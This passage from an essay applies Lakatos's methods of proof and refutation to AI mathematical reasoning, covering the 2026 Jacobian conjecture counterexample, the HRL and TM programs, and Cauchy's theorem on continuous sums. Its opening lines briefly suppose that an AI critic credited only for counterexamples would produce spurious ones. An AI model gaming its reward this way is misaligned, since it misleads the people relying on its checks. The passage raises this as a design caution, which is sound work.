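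Applying the Teacher's rule too eagerly to machines is risky. If an AI critic gets credit only for counterexamples, it will also produce spurious ones for true claims, and someone who doesn't check them will revise correct theorems. The critic should be able to report that it searched and found no counterexample, without treating this as proof that none exists.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a counterexample settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of complex numbers and return a list of the same length, with each entry a polynomial in the inputs. The map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its partial derivatives, describes how the map stretches or squeezes space near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally invertible, which means that different inputs near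 that point have different outputs, so one can recover the input from the output.

According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero derivative has the form *az* + *b*. With more variables, a proof has to rule out two distant inputs having the same output. Cook (2026) sums up what mathematicians now know in the title of a blog post, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*.

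The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two calculations are enough to verify the counterexample. The first shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, because all the terms containing x, y or z cancel. The second shows that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, the last of the three formulas gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A map that sends three points to one place can't have an inverse, so the conjecture is false in three variables. It is also false in more than three, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

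In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle and noted that a Lean verification appeared on the day of the announcement. Here, a proof assistant gives extra assurance about a calculation that people can also do by hand. The conjecture is still open in two variables.

Terence Tao explains where the map comes from in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He begins by noting how unlikely it looks. The determinant could have had degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. A blind search would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

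Tao's explanation simplifies a geometric account that others had already given. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of (t − 1) and (t² − 5t + 6), of (t − 2) and (t² − 4t + 3), and of (t − 3) and (t² − 3t + 2). Three different inputs give the same output, so this multiplication is not globally invertible.

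But it is locally invertible if the linear and quadratic factors have no root in common and their scale is fixed. If the linear factor is known to be close to t − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, the cubic's root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. The scale must be fixed because doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. The resultant of the two factors is zero exactly when they share a root, and Tao meets both conditions by setting it equal to 1.

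The inputs that satisfy this equation form a curved four-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs of factors whose product lies in a three-dimensional slice of the space of cubics. For the right choice of slice, a polynomial change of variables turns the space of these pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing out the multiplication in the new variables gives Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes. Tao verifies by calculation that the slice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

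### When there is no proof to repair

AI systems refuted two other well-known conjectures in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the claim that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n*. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts wrote that month that Lean had accepted the disproof. Both conjectures are about rates of growth, so no single set of points or polyhedron could refute them. Each refutation needed a proof about infinitely many cases, which took far more work to check than Alpöge's map.

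None of these three conjectures had an accepted proof, which reveals a gap in Lakatos's model as a guide for AI reasoners. His method of repair starts from a failed proof. For example, the nested cubes broke the flattening step in Cauchy's proof, and this suggested a condition to add to the theorem. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is global, but the question of whether it is also local doesn't arise, because there was no proof with lemmas for it to refute.

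A reviser could restrict the conjecture to two variables. That version excludes Alpöge's map and might be true, but the map alone gives no reason to believe the two-variable version and doesn't show why a third variable should make a difference. Anyone with a faulty proof of the original conjecture can check each step against the counterexample, and at least one must fail. This would locate an error in that proof but might not reveal anything about the problem itself.

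People had to work out afterwards why the counterexample works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI came up with it without explaining it. They show that a few simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they don't explain its coefficients. Tao's derivation also produces the coefficients. It partly fills the role of a failed lemma in Lakatos's method, because anyone who proposes an extra condition to save the conjecture can ask whether that condition rules out the multiplication of polynomials, and which part of the construction it blocks.

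## Giving up, excluding cases or narrowing the claim

Once a counterexample has survived checking, the reviser has to decide what to give up. The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue sometimes leave the proof unchanged and instead drop the conjecture, deny that the counterexample counts, reinterpret it, or add exceptions to the claim. These responses are quick, and they may be the best available when there is no proof to repair, as with the Jacobian conjecture.

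### Surrender

Gamma wants to surrender the conjecture as soon as Alpha produces the nested cubes. He argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten, so the class should drop it and try something radically new. He is right about the conjecture itself. If the nested cubes are a polyhedron, V − E + F = 2 does not hold for every polyhedron.

The Teacher gives up the conjecture but keeps the proof, and reminds Gamma that Columbus found something interesting without reaching India. The proof still shows that the nested cubes fail at the flattening step. Abandoning the whole subject would also discard the cases in which the formula works, such as prisms and pyramids, and the class would never find out why it works for them.

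Starting a new attempt often takes an AI system little compute, but if it deletes a failed argument without working out which step was wrong, it may use the same step again. It should at least keep the counterexample and test the next attempt against it.

### Monster-barring: Delta's definitions

Delta refuses to give up any part of the theorem because the class has proved it. He says the supposed counterexample, the nested cubes, is a monster and not a polyhedron. The Teacher later names this method monster-barring, which means redefining a term so that the counterexample no longer counts as a case.

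Gamma starts from an ordinary definition of a polyhedron as a solid whose surface consists of polygons. Delta then adds a requirement each time somebody produces a counterexample.

| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cubes | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, not a solid |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two polygons meet at every edge |
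| Two tetrahedra sharing a corner | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | One can get from any polygon to any other without passing through a vertex |
| Urchin | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices |
| Picture-frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through every point in space there is a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | An edge has two vertices |

The definition's requirements are tailored to exclude the twin tetrahedra. If the two solids share an edge, four faces meet at it, and if they share only a corner, every route from one to the other goes through that corner. The German mathematician August Möbius used the definition for this purpose in 1865. Lakatos complains that modern textbooks repeat it without explaining where it came from.

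The urchin is a spiky solid that Kepler described in 1619. Its faces are 12 five-pointed stars, and it meets every requirement Delta has set so far. Delta replies that a star is not a polygon, because its edges cross. Gamma thinks the edges cross only because the star is drawn on a flat blackboard. If you build it from wooden rods and lift one of them a little, the rods no longer touch where they cross. Delta then asks what the area of a star could be, and Gamma offers to define it. They are now arguing about "polygon", a word in the definition of "polyhedron", and by the time they get to the cylinder they are arguing about "edge", a word in the definition of "polygon".

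The picture-frame has a joint running diagonally across each corner, which gives it 16 four-sided faces. Any plane through a point in the hole meets the frame in two separate polygons, so Delta's rule about planes excludes it. The French mathematician E. de Jonquières proposed this rule in 1890. Lakatos points out in a footnote that it also excludes some solids with dents but no holes. Those solids satisfy Euler's formula, so the new definition removes valid examples along with the counterexample.

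Excluding a case can be reasonable, because whether it refutes a claim depends on what the words mean. The Teacher admits that he never defined "polyhedron" and had assumed that everybody could recognize one. When people disagree, they need a definition, and the best one may well leave out the awkward case. Mathematicians exclude 1 from the primes for this kind of reason. If 1 were a prime, 6 would be 2 × 3 but also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that a number has only one factorization into primes would need an exception. This exclusion is well known, and it simplifies many other theorems too.

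The main drawback of excluding cases is that people stop studying them. Lakatos quotes the French mathematician Charles Hermite, who in 1893 turned away with "a shudder of horror" from continuous functions that have no derivatives. Such functions are now a standard part of analysis. In the dialogue, Gamma calls Alpha's examples "hopeful monsters", a phrase from genetics for mutants that might start a new line of evolution.

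A sign of misuse is that an author offers new definitions one at a time, each just after a counterexample, and presents each as what the word had always meant. Alpha remarks that Delta's old concept seems to have as many hidden clauses as there are counterexamples. The Teacher asks for a counterexample that satisfies even the strictest definition proposed, instead of arguing about which one is right. An AI critic could likewise accept the author's new definition for the sake of argument and look for a counterexample that satisfies it.

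The Teacher excludes only Alpha's "Perfect Definition" from this contest. After the twin tetrahedra, Alpha had mockingly advised Delta to define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The theorem would then be true by definition, and nobody would need to investigate polyhedra any further. Real mathematicians came close to adopting this definition. Ludwig Schläfli wrote in 1852 that the urchin is not a genuine polyhedron because it doesn't satisfy the formula, and in 1860 Richard Baltzer suggested a special name for the "non-genuine" polyhedra that break it.

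### Monster-adjustment: counting the urchin again

Another pupil, Rho, accepts the urchin as a polyhedron but thinks Gamma has misread it. Each star has five points, which appear on the surface of the solid as separate triangles. Counting these triangles as the faces gives 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. This is monster-adjustment, which means reinterpreting a counterexample so that it agrees with the claim.

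It is worth checking whether a counterexample has been misread, because people and language models do misread examples. If somebody offers 0 as a counterexample to a theorem about positive whole numbers, the correct response is to point out the mistake, and the theorem needs no change. Rho's reading of the urchin is consistent, but it describes a different object. The surface with 12 star-shaped faces still has V − E + F = −6. Kepler's drawing used shading to show which triangles belonged to the same star, so both readings were already available.

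The picture frame shows how easily one can abuse the method. Erasing the diagonal joints turns the front and back into one ring-shaped face each. The frame then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the formula seems to work even though the frame still has a hole through it.

Applying the same reading to another solid exposes this. Suppose a small cube sits in the middle of one face of a larger cube. If ring-shaped faces are allowed, this solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, not 2. The reading that makes the frame fit Euler's formula therefore creates a new counterexample. Anyone who counts a ring as one face for the frame but cuts it into pieces for the two cubes is choosing the reading to get the result they want.

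### Exception-barring: listing the failures or retreating

Beta, unlike Delta and Rho, eventually accepts the counterexamples as they are and changes the theorem. This method, exception-barring, has two forms. In piecemeal exclusion, the reviser finds a description that covers the counterexamples and excludes whatever fits it. The theorem about polyhedra becomes "V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra without cavities", and after the picture-frame counterexample, "without cavities or tunnels". In strategic withdrawal, the reviser starts from cases where the theorem holds and restricts the theorem to a range that seems safe, such as convex polyhedra. A solid is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

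Both forms are more honest than what Delta does, because a reader can see that the theorem now covers less. Piecemeal exclusion keeps most of the original claim, but the reviser can't know that the list of exceptions is complete. The clause about cavities and tunnels, for example, doesn't exclude twin tetrahedra. Withdrawal to convex polyhedra avoids all of Alpha's counterexamples, but it also excludes a cube with a small dent in one face, which satisfies the formula. A reviser can easily narrow the claim too far, since a narrower claim is nearly always safer.

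The formula n² + n + 41 shows both problems without any dispute over definitions. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, it gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime, and the values stay prime up to n = 39, where it gives 1,601. After checking these forty cases, somebody might well conjecture that the value is always prime. But n = 40 gives 1,681 = 41², and n = 41 gives 1,763 = 41 × 43.

Piecemeal exclusion would remove 40 and 41, then 44, where the formula gives 43 × 47, then 49, where it gives 47 × 53. The exclusions never end, because every n leads to a failure further on. If the formula's value at n is m, its value at n + m is m(m + 2n + 2), which is not prime because both factors are larger than 1. For example, 0 leads to 41, 1 leads to 44 and 2 leads to 49.

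Excluding whole classes doesn't remove every counterexample either. Excluding every n from 40 onwards for which the value is divisible by 41 removes 40, 41, 81, 82 and infinitely many others, but not 44. Excluding values divisible by 43 as well still leaves 49, and no finite list of factors is enough. The reviser can always write "except where the value is not prime", but that repeats Alpha's Perfect Definition.

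Strategic withdrawal narrows the conjecture to "n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39". This is true, and a computer can confirm it instantly, but it only repeats the results of the forty checks that led to the conjecture.

A better revision, which neither method would be likely to produce, is that n² + n + 41 has no prime factor smaller than 41 for any whole number n ≥ 0. To prove it, suppose a prime p below 41 divides the value at n. Let r be the remainder when n is divided by p. Then p also divides the value at r. But r is at most 36, so the value there is one of the primes already checked. All of these are at least 41, so p can't divide any of them.

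This theorem covers infinitely many cases, including 40 and 41. It also explains the original run of primes, because a number below 41² with no prime factor smaller than 41 must be prime. Withdrawing the original guess discarded the part of it that was true.

### HRL: agents with different examples

Alison Pease built a program called HRL for a 2007 PhD thesis to find out whether a computer could carry out Lakatos's methods and whether this would be useful. The original source code appears to be lost, but a later developer rebuilt a version from the compiled files. This version, *HRLPlus*, comes with a description of how the program works.

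HRL runs several "students" and a "teacher". Each student has its own copy of HR, an earlier program by Simon Colton that starts from a set of objects, such as numbers or animals, and forms concepts about them. HR then conjectures whatever holds for all those objects. A student sends its conjectures to the others, and any student whose collection contains a counterexample sends it back. The students then propose changes.

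The four main methods differ in where the program looks for the change:

- For piecemeal exclusion, it looks for a property that makes the counterexample fail, and excludes objects of that type.
- For strategic withdrawal, it generalizes from the objects that satisfy the conjecture, and limits the conjecture to objects of that type.
- For monster-barring, it argues that the conjecture was about a different type of object.
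- For lemma-incorporation, which changes the theorem or its proof where a step has failed, it needs a faulty proof to start from.

The students disagree because they start with different examples. If a student's collection contains no counterexample to its conjecture, it learns of the problem only from another student whose collection does. Several copies of one language model would need a similar source of variety, or they may all overlook the same case.

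*HRLPlus* includes three sample sessions. In one, three students discuss animals and bar the platypus. Someone who believes that mammals never lay eggs can keep that belief by denying that the platypus is a mammal. In another session, the students have different ideas of what counts as a group, an algebraic structure. Arguing about what the word means is useful here because the definition itself is in dispute.

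In the third session, which is about numbers, two students arrive at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The words "greater than 2" exclude the only known exception. The person who set up the session had supplied the main concepts, so the result shows that a program can reach a well-known conjecture by exchanging examples, but not that it could have picked out the right concepts by itself.

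The rebuilt program can also pass conjectures to the proof assistant Isabelle. One Isabelle tool searches for a proof for up to 30 seconds. If it fails, another searches for a counterexample for up to 120 seconds. If both fail, the conjecture stays open.

### TM: altering a false statement until a proof works

HRL's students can discuss a change without proving anything, but *The TM system for repairing non-theorems* (Colton and Pease, 2005) describes a program that reports only changes it can prove. TM (Theorem Modifier) takes a set of axioms and a conjecture that may not follow from them, and looks for an extra condition under which the conjecture is true. It combines HR with Otter, which searches for proofs, and Mace, which searches for examples.

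1. Otter tries to prove the conjecture, and then its negation. If the negation follows from the axioms, the conjecture fails everywhere and no extra condition can save it.
2. Otter checks whether the conjecture holds exactly when the structure has a single element, or exactly when it has more than one.
3. Mace looks for small structures, usually with one to eight elements, that satisfy the conjecture, and for others that violate it.
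4. HR invents concepts that apply to some of these examples and not to others, for instance by negating a concept or combining two.
5. TM keeps the concepts that apply only to supporting examples, and Otter tries to prove the conjecture with each of them as an added condition.

TM turns the false claim that all groups are Abelian into a narrower, true one. A group is a set with an operation that works roughly like addition or multiplication, and it is Abelian if the order doesn't matter, so that *ab* = *ba*. Mace finds non-Abelian groups with six and eight elements. HR produces, among other concepts, the self-inverse group, in which every element is its own inverse. Otter then proves that all self-inverse groups are Abelian. In such a group, *ab* is its own inverse. The inverse of *ab* is also the inverse of *b* times the inverse of *a*, which is *ba*, so *ab* = *ba*.

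TM uses both forms of exception-barring, but in practice they are the same operation. Whenever HR forms a concept, it also forms the negation, so excluding the structures that fit a concept limits the claim to those that fit its negation. Excluding a single structure was harder. Describing the structure to Otter took so many extra formulas that Otter could rarely finish the proof, so TM does this only for structures with one element.

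Colton and Pease tested TM on 98 false statements about groups, rings and other algebraic systems. Nine came directly from TPTP, a library of problems for theorem provers. They made the others by altering true theorems, for example by removing an axiom or moving a bracket, and discarded the unsuitable ones. They report that TM produced meaningful modifications for 81 of the 98, including seven of the nine from TPTP.

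The 81 successes vary widely in value. In 24 of them, TM found only that the conjecture holds exactly when the structure has one element, which is correct but usually leaves very little of the original claim. Another 18 came with a warning that the added condition might make the theorem trivial, though the researchers read them and judged them acceptable. The remaining 39 raised no such concerns. The test also somewhat favoured TM, because a damaged theorem always has at least one true statement close to it, the original theorem, while a false conjecture in research may have none.

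The warnings flag a new form of Alpha's Perfect Definition. One damaged theorem was about groups in which every element multiplied by itself gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. TM's modification added the condition that the group is Abelian, which gave the theorem that such a group is Abelian if it is Abelian. Otter can detect this by proving that the added condition alone implies the conclusion.

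But the same check also flags useful results. One concludes that *b* = *c* whenever *ab* = *ac*, under the added condition that *a*(*ab*) = *b* for all *a* and *b*. The condition implies the conclusion, since multiplying both sides by *a* gives *b* = *c*, but it doesn't restate it. TM therefore shows these results separately instead of deleting them.

TM does not flag some weak results. One statement from the library concerned commutators, expressions of the form *xyx*⁻¹*y*⁻¹ that measure how far a group is from being Abelian. Mace found four groups that satisfied the statement and no counterexample, and TM restricted the statement to self-inverse groups. Self-inverse groups are Abelian, so all their commutators equal the identity and the restricted statement is trivially true, although the researchers present this as an example of TM working properly.

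This example also shows that TM can narrow a claim without a counterexample. It does so whenever Otter fails to prove the claim in the time allowed, whether the claim is false or just hard to prove. In another example, about rings (structures with addition and multiplication), Mace found seven rings that satisfied the conjecture and six that didn't. HR's only usable condition covered three of the seven. The resulting theorem is proved, but it leaves out four known rings for which the conclusion holds. TM had no step for widening it afterwards.

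When HR had three times as many steps and could keep alternative definitions of the same concept, the number of repaired statements rose only from 79 to 81. The average number of modifications per statement rose from 0.8 to 3.1, and the average time from 73 to 253 seconds. The longer search therefore mostly gave the user more versions to choose from. TM had some ways to flag dull versions, but no way to identify which of the others would interest a mathematician.

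Neither program could invent the kind of proof that Lakatos's class starts with. Someone has to give HRL a faulty proof before it can look for the faulty step. Otter finds proofs, but only after HR has proposed a condition that fits the examples. TM never analyses why the original argument failed, though Colton and Pease were still working on a version that would. A language model can now write a first proof and suggest conditions in ordinary language, so it could do much of what these programs could not. It would still need something like Otter and Mace to check its suggestions.

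### When an AI reasoner should exclude a case

Exclusion works well when the reviser can describe the failing cases without mentioning the conclusion, and can explain why they fail. For example, the claim that every positive whole number has an even number of divisors holds for 6, whose divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6, but fails for 1, 4 and 9. These are all squares, and the claim is true of every number that is not a square. The divisors of a number come in pairs that multiply to give it, such as 2 and 3 for 6. A divisor pairs with itself only when it is the number's square root, so excluding the squares removes all of the failing cases and no others.

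If an AI reasoner's only reason for excluding cases is that the claim fails there, the narrower claim can still be useful to somebody who needs a reliable answer now. An engineer who will only use n² + n + 41 for n below 40 can rely on the forty checks. The reasoner should state the range and the known failures, and admit that it has no other reason for the restriction. It should also test the restricted claim on cases it did not use to choose the restriction.

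A second exception is a good moment to stop excluding cases one by one. Here the second exception, 41 × 43, shares a factor with the first, 41², which suggests that the first was not an accident. Since n² + n + 41 = n(n + 1) + 41, the expression is divisible by 41 whenever n or n + 1 is. A reasoner that notices this knows there are infinitely many exceptions and can look for a different kind of claim.

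## Repairing the proof through the lemma that failed

When a counterexample refutes both the conjecture and one of the lemmas in Cauchy's proof, the Teacher keeps the proof and makes the false lemma a condition of the theorem. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation. The pupils who redefine "polyhedron" or list exceptions never go back to the proof.

### Two lemmas become two conditions

The picture-frame refutes the flattening lemma, because its surface won't lie flat no matter which face one removes. Alpha explains that the surfaces that do flatten are the ones that can be inflated into a ball. The frame inflates only into the shape of an inner tube. The Teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if its surface can lie flat once a face is removed, and he restricts the theorem to simple polyhedra.

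The new theorem also covers cases that Beta's theorem about convex polyhedra needlessly excluded, such as a cube with one face pushed in to a point, for which 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. No step of Cauchy's proof uses convexity. The Teacher doesn't object to starting from a safe case such as convex polyhedra, as long as the author then checks where the proof uses each assumption and drops the ones it never uses.

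Alpha refutes the new theorem with the crested cube, a cube with a smaller one in the middle of its top face. It is simple, but its ring-shaped face breaks the triangulation step:

| Stage | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| Whole crested cube | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |
| Bottom face removed, the rest flattened | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 |
| One line drawn across the ring-shaped face | 16 − 25 + 10 = 1 |
| A second line drawn across it | 16 − 26 + 11 = 1 |

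The first line adds an edge without adding a face, which accounts for the difference between 3 and 2. The Teacher therefore adds a second condition, that any diagonal of a face cuts it in two. He calls such faces simply-connected. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply-connected faces.

Delta asks why the class doesn't save time by turning every lemma into a condition at once. Since that would add trivial conditions too, the class agrees to leave out any lemma that follows from trivial truths or from the conditions already listed. The lemma about removing triangles in a suitable order follows from the others, so it does not become a condition.

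### The cylinder and the hidden lemma

Gamma refutes this version with the cylinder, for which 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. He argues that it meets both conditions. It is simple because, without its bottom, it flattens into a disc with a ring around it. The second condition requires only that every diagonal cut a face in two. A diagonal joins two vertices, and the cylinder has no vertices, so it has no diagonal that could violate the condition.

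Alpha first calls the cylinder a joke, then claims that the proof had always contained two hidden lemmas: that the surface stays in one piece whichever face one removes, and that each face has at least one diagonal. The cylinder fails both, since removing its side leaves two separate discs and none of its faces has a diagonal.

Gamma objects that nobody had these lemmas in mind before the cylinder appeared, and another pupil reminds Alpha that he used to laugh at Delta for discovering hidden clauses in his definitions. Something similar happened outside the classroom in 1869, when J. C. Becker pointed out that Cauchy had silently assumed all polyhedra to be simple, and called this an error. Ernst Steinitz later insisted that mathematicians must have noticed that the theorem did not always hold.

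Gamma accepts the cylinder as a real counterexample to the theorem as stated and openly adds the missing lemmas. He and Alpha end up with much the same list of lemmas, but only Gamma admits that the previous theorem was false, which anyone who had relied on it needs to know.

Alpha's wording would also exclude the tetrahedron, because it requires every face to have a diagonal and a triangle has none. Gamma's version is better because it requires only that diagonals can cut every non-triangular face into triangles. This condition seems to be enough, because such a face is a disc, and cutting a disc out of a ball's surface leaves the rest in one piece.

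Alpha finally retreats to the claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra on which one can perform Cauchy's procedure. Nobody can refute this, but a reader can't learn from it which polyhedra those are.

### Lakatos's rules

Behind Gamma's repair is what Lakatos calls the Principle of Retransmission of Falsity. If the conclusion is false for some case, at least one lemma must be false for it too. When every listed lemma holds, the list is incomplete. The first four rules of the method are:

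1. Try both to prove the conjecture and to refute it. List the non-trivial lemmas, and look for counterexamples to them as well as to the conjecture.
2. If a case refutes the conjecture, find a suitable lemma that it also refutes and make that lemma a condition. Don't dismiss the case as a monster, and state all hidden lemmas.
3. If a case refutes a lemma, check whether it also refutes the conjecture. If it does, apply rule 2.
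4. If it refutes only the lemma, try to replace the lemma with one that survives.

Rule 2 requires a "suitable" lemma because not every lemma that the cylinder breaks will repair the proof. Gamma thinks any of them will do, but another pupil, Lambda, points out that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then qualify. That lemma also excludes the cube and has nothing to do with the proof. It still admits other counterexamples, such as a turned wooden post with 17 circular ridges. The post has 17 edges, 18 faces and no vertices, so 0 − 17 + 18 = 1, not 2.

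The logician Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, argues that ordinary logic can describe this whole pattern. The conjecture is that every object with property A has property B. The proof claims that A implies each of the lemmas A₁ to Aₙ, and that the lemmas together imply B:

A₁(x) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(x) → B(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A global-only counterexample shows that this implication is false. The reviser looks for a further property Aₙ₊₁ that makes the implication valid and adds that property to A as a condition.

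Feferman's version rules out the 17 edges, because the wooden post shows that the implication would still be false. But it lets the reviser choose B itself as the extra property, which gives the useless theorem that V − E + F = 2 whenever V − E + F = 2. The reviser can use logic to establish that a repair is valid, but still has to look at the proof to find one that explains anything.

### Cauchy's theorem about continuous sums

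Lakatos's second case comes from calculus and concerns series of functions, which are endless sums f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + ⋯. A series converges at x if its running totals there approach a definite value. In an 1821 textbook, Cauchy stated that if every term is continuous (roughly, its graph has no jumps) and the series converges for every x, then the sum is continuous.

Fourier had already used a series that contradicts this in an 1807 memoir on heat:

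sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Every term is continuous. Between −π and π the sum is x/2, so it rises towards π/2 as x approaches π. At π it is 0, and just beyond π it is close to −π/2. According to Feferman, Cauchy knew this series but did not recognize it as a counterexample. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out the exception in 1826. He restricted himself to power series, sums of the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and did not look for the faulty step in Cauchy's proof. Philipp Seidel went back to the proof in 1847 and found that step.

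In modern notation, let f(x) be the full sum and sₙ(x) the sum of the first n terms. The proof has to show that f(y) is close to f(x) whenever y is close to x. It splits the difference into three parts:

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|

The last part is small if n is large, because the series converges at x. The middle part is small if y is close enough to x, because a sum of n continuous functions is continuous. The first part is small if n is large, because the series converges at y. But an n large enough for x may be too small for y. Raising n changes sₙ, so y may have to move closer to x to keep the middle part small, and the new y may need a still larger n.

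This happens with Fourier's series near π. At π itself every term is 0, so even one term gives the right answer. At a distance d below π, the first n terms add up to at most n × d, while the full sum is about 1.57. Getting within 0.5 of the full sum takes more than 100 terms at a distance of 0.01 and more than 1,000 at 0.001. The number of terms needed keeps growing as d shrinks, so no single n works for every point near π.

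The hidden lemma is that a single N works for all x. Mathematicians now call this uniform convergence. For every ε > 0 there must be an N such that |f(x) − sₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all x. In ordinary convergence, N may depend on x. With uniform convergence as a condition, Cauchy's argument works, and Fourier's series no longer refutes the theorem because it doesn't converge uniformly. In the study by Zouak and colleagues, the language model offered x, x², x³ and so on as a counterexample to a true theorem. That sequence is a good counterexample to Cauchy's version, but the model had been given the corrected one.

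Uniform convergence is a proof-generated concept, meaning that mathematicians defined it because a proof turned out to need it. Someone who studied only examples of convergent series would have had little reason to single it out. Currie explains that students find such definitions arbitrary until they learn which simpler conjecture failed and what refuted it.

A concept from a repaired proof gains support if other proofs need it too, so uniform convergence has support that "having at least 17 edges" lacks. Feferman notes that the physicist George Stokes discovered uniform convergence independently, and that theorems about exchanging limits and integrals also depend on it.

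### Winning back lost cases

Each new condition makes a theorem safer but reduces what it covers. Between 0 and 1, for example, the functions xⁿ − x²ⁿ approach 0 at every point as n grows, and 0 is continuous. But each function reaches ¼ somewhere, so the convergence isn't uniform and Seidel's condition excludes them. Likewise, a picture-frame with ring-shaped faces at the front and back breaks both conditions of the theorem about polyhedra, yet it satisfies Euler's formula.

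The pupil Omega wants the class to recover such cases. Under rule 4 one can patch a lemma, but he also takes the rule to allow replacing the whole proof with a deeper one, meaning one that covers more. He compares three proofs of Euler's formula:

| Proof | Main idea | What the polyhedron needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre, 1794 | Project the faces from a point inside onto a surrounding sphere | A point inside from which no face hides another |
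| Gergonne, 1812–13 | Look in through one transparent face and treat the view as a flat network | A face through which the whole inside is visible |
| Cauchy, 1811 | Remove a face and flatten the rest | A surface that one can inflate into a ball |

A U-shaped block has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and satisfies the formula. Only Cauchy's proof covers it, because the arms of the U block the views that Legendre's and Gergonne's proofs require. Lakatos has Omega rank Legendre's proof lowest, which seems to be a mistake, because Legendre's proof works for an eight-pointed star made of two interlocking tetrahedra and Gergonne's doesn't. Every face of the star is visible from its centre, but no face has the whole inside in view.

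Beta concludes that these proofs establish three different theorems that started from the same conjecture. None of them covers the great stellated dodecahedron, a solid with star-shaped faces for which 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. A later proof by Henri Poincaré does. According to Currie, it uses vector algebra and even explains the cylinder, but it leaves out polyhedra that are not simply connected, such as the picture-frame. Omega hopes for a final proof that covers every polyhedron satisfying the formula and no others. The Teacher thinks such a proof is worth looking for, but sees no reason to reject good proofs that fall short of it.

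One can also widen the question. The pupil Zeta points out that the class originally wanted to know how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, and got stuck on the number 2 only because the first examples all gave it. Lakatos makes this a fifth rule: look for a deeper theorem that the counterexamples no longer refute. Currie treats it as a second part of the method. The reviser studies what the counterexamples lack, then adds a quantity to the formula that is zero in the original cases. For solids with *t* tunnels, *c* cavities and *r* ring-shaped faces, the result is:

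V − E + F = 2 − 2*t* + 2*c* + *r*

This formula gives 0 for the picture-frame, 4 for the nested cubes, 3 for the crested cube, and 2 for the frame with two ring-shaped faces, where the tunnel and the rings cancel out. It doesn't cover the twin tetrahedra, but four solids that were exceptions or puzzles are now examples of one formula, which excluding cases could not have achieved.

### How much of mathematics works like this?

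Feferman agrees with much of Lakatos but complains that he "plays only one tune on a single instrument". Mathematicians gave imaginary numbers a rigorous foundation without a counterexample forcing them to. They developed group theory and linear algebra to organize large amounts of material, without first having to refute a proof. Corfield (2002) makes a related criticism, that the knowledge Lakatos cared most about still consisted of theoretical statements.

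Feferman also observes that all of Lakatos's conjectures have the form "every A is B", but much of mathematics doesn't take that form. The claim that 641 divides 2³² + 1 can be checked with a single calculation, and the claim that a regular 17-sided polygon can be constructed with ruler and compass calls for a construction. If either claim had been false, there would have been no class of cases to narrow. Arithmetic raises another difficulty for Lakatos because, in Feferman's view, nobody has ever seriously doubted what the positive whole numbers are.

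These objections seem right about mathematics as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the general patterns are not peculiar to polyhedra, since Lakatos also applied them to analysis, but that is only two cases. For an AI reasoner, the objections mainly limit when to use the method. It suits a general claim with a faulty proof, which is a situation a reasoner can recognize.

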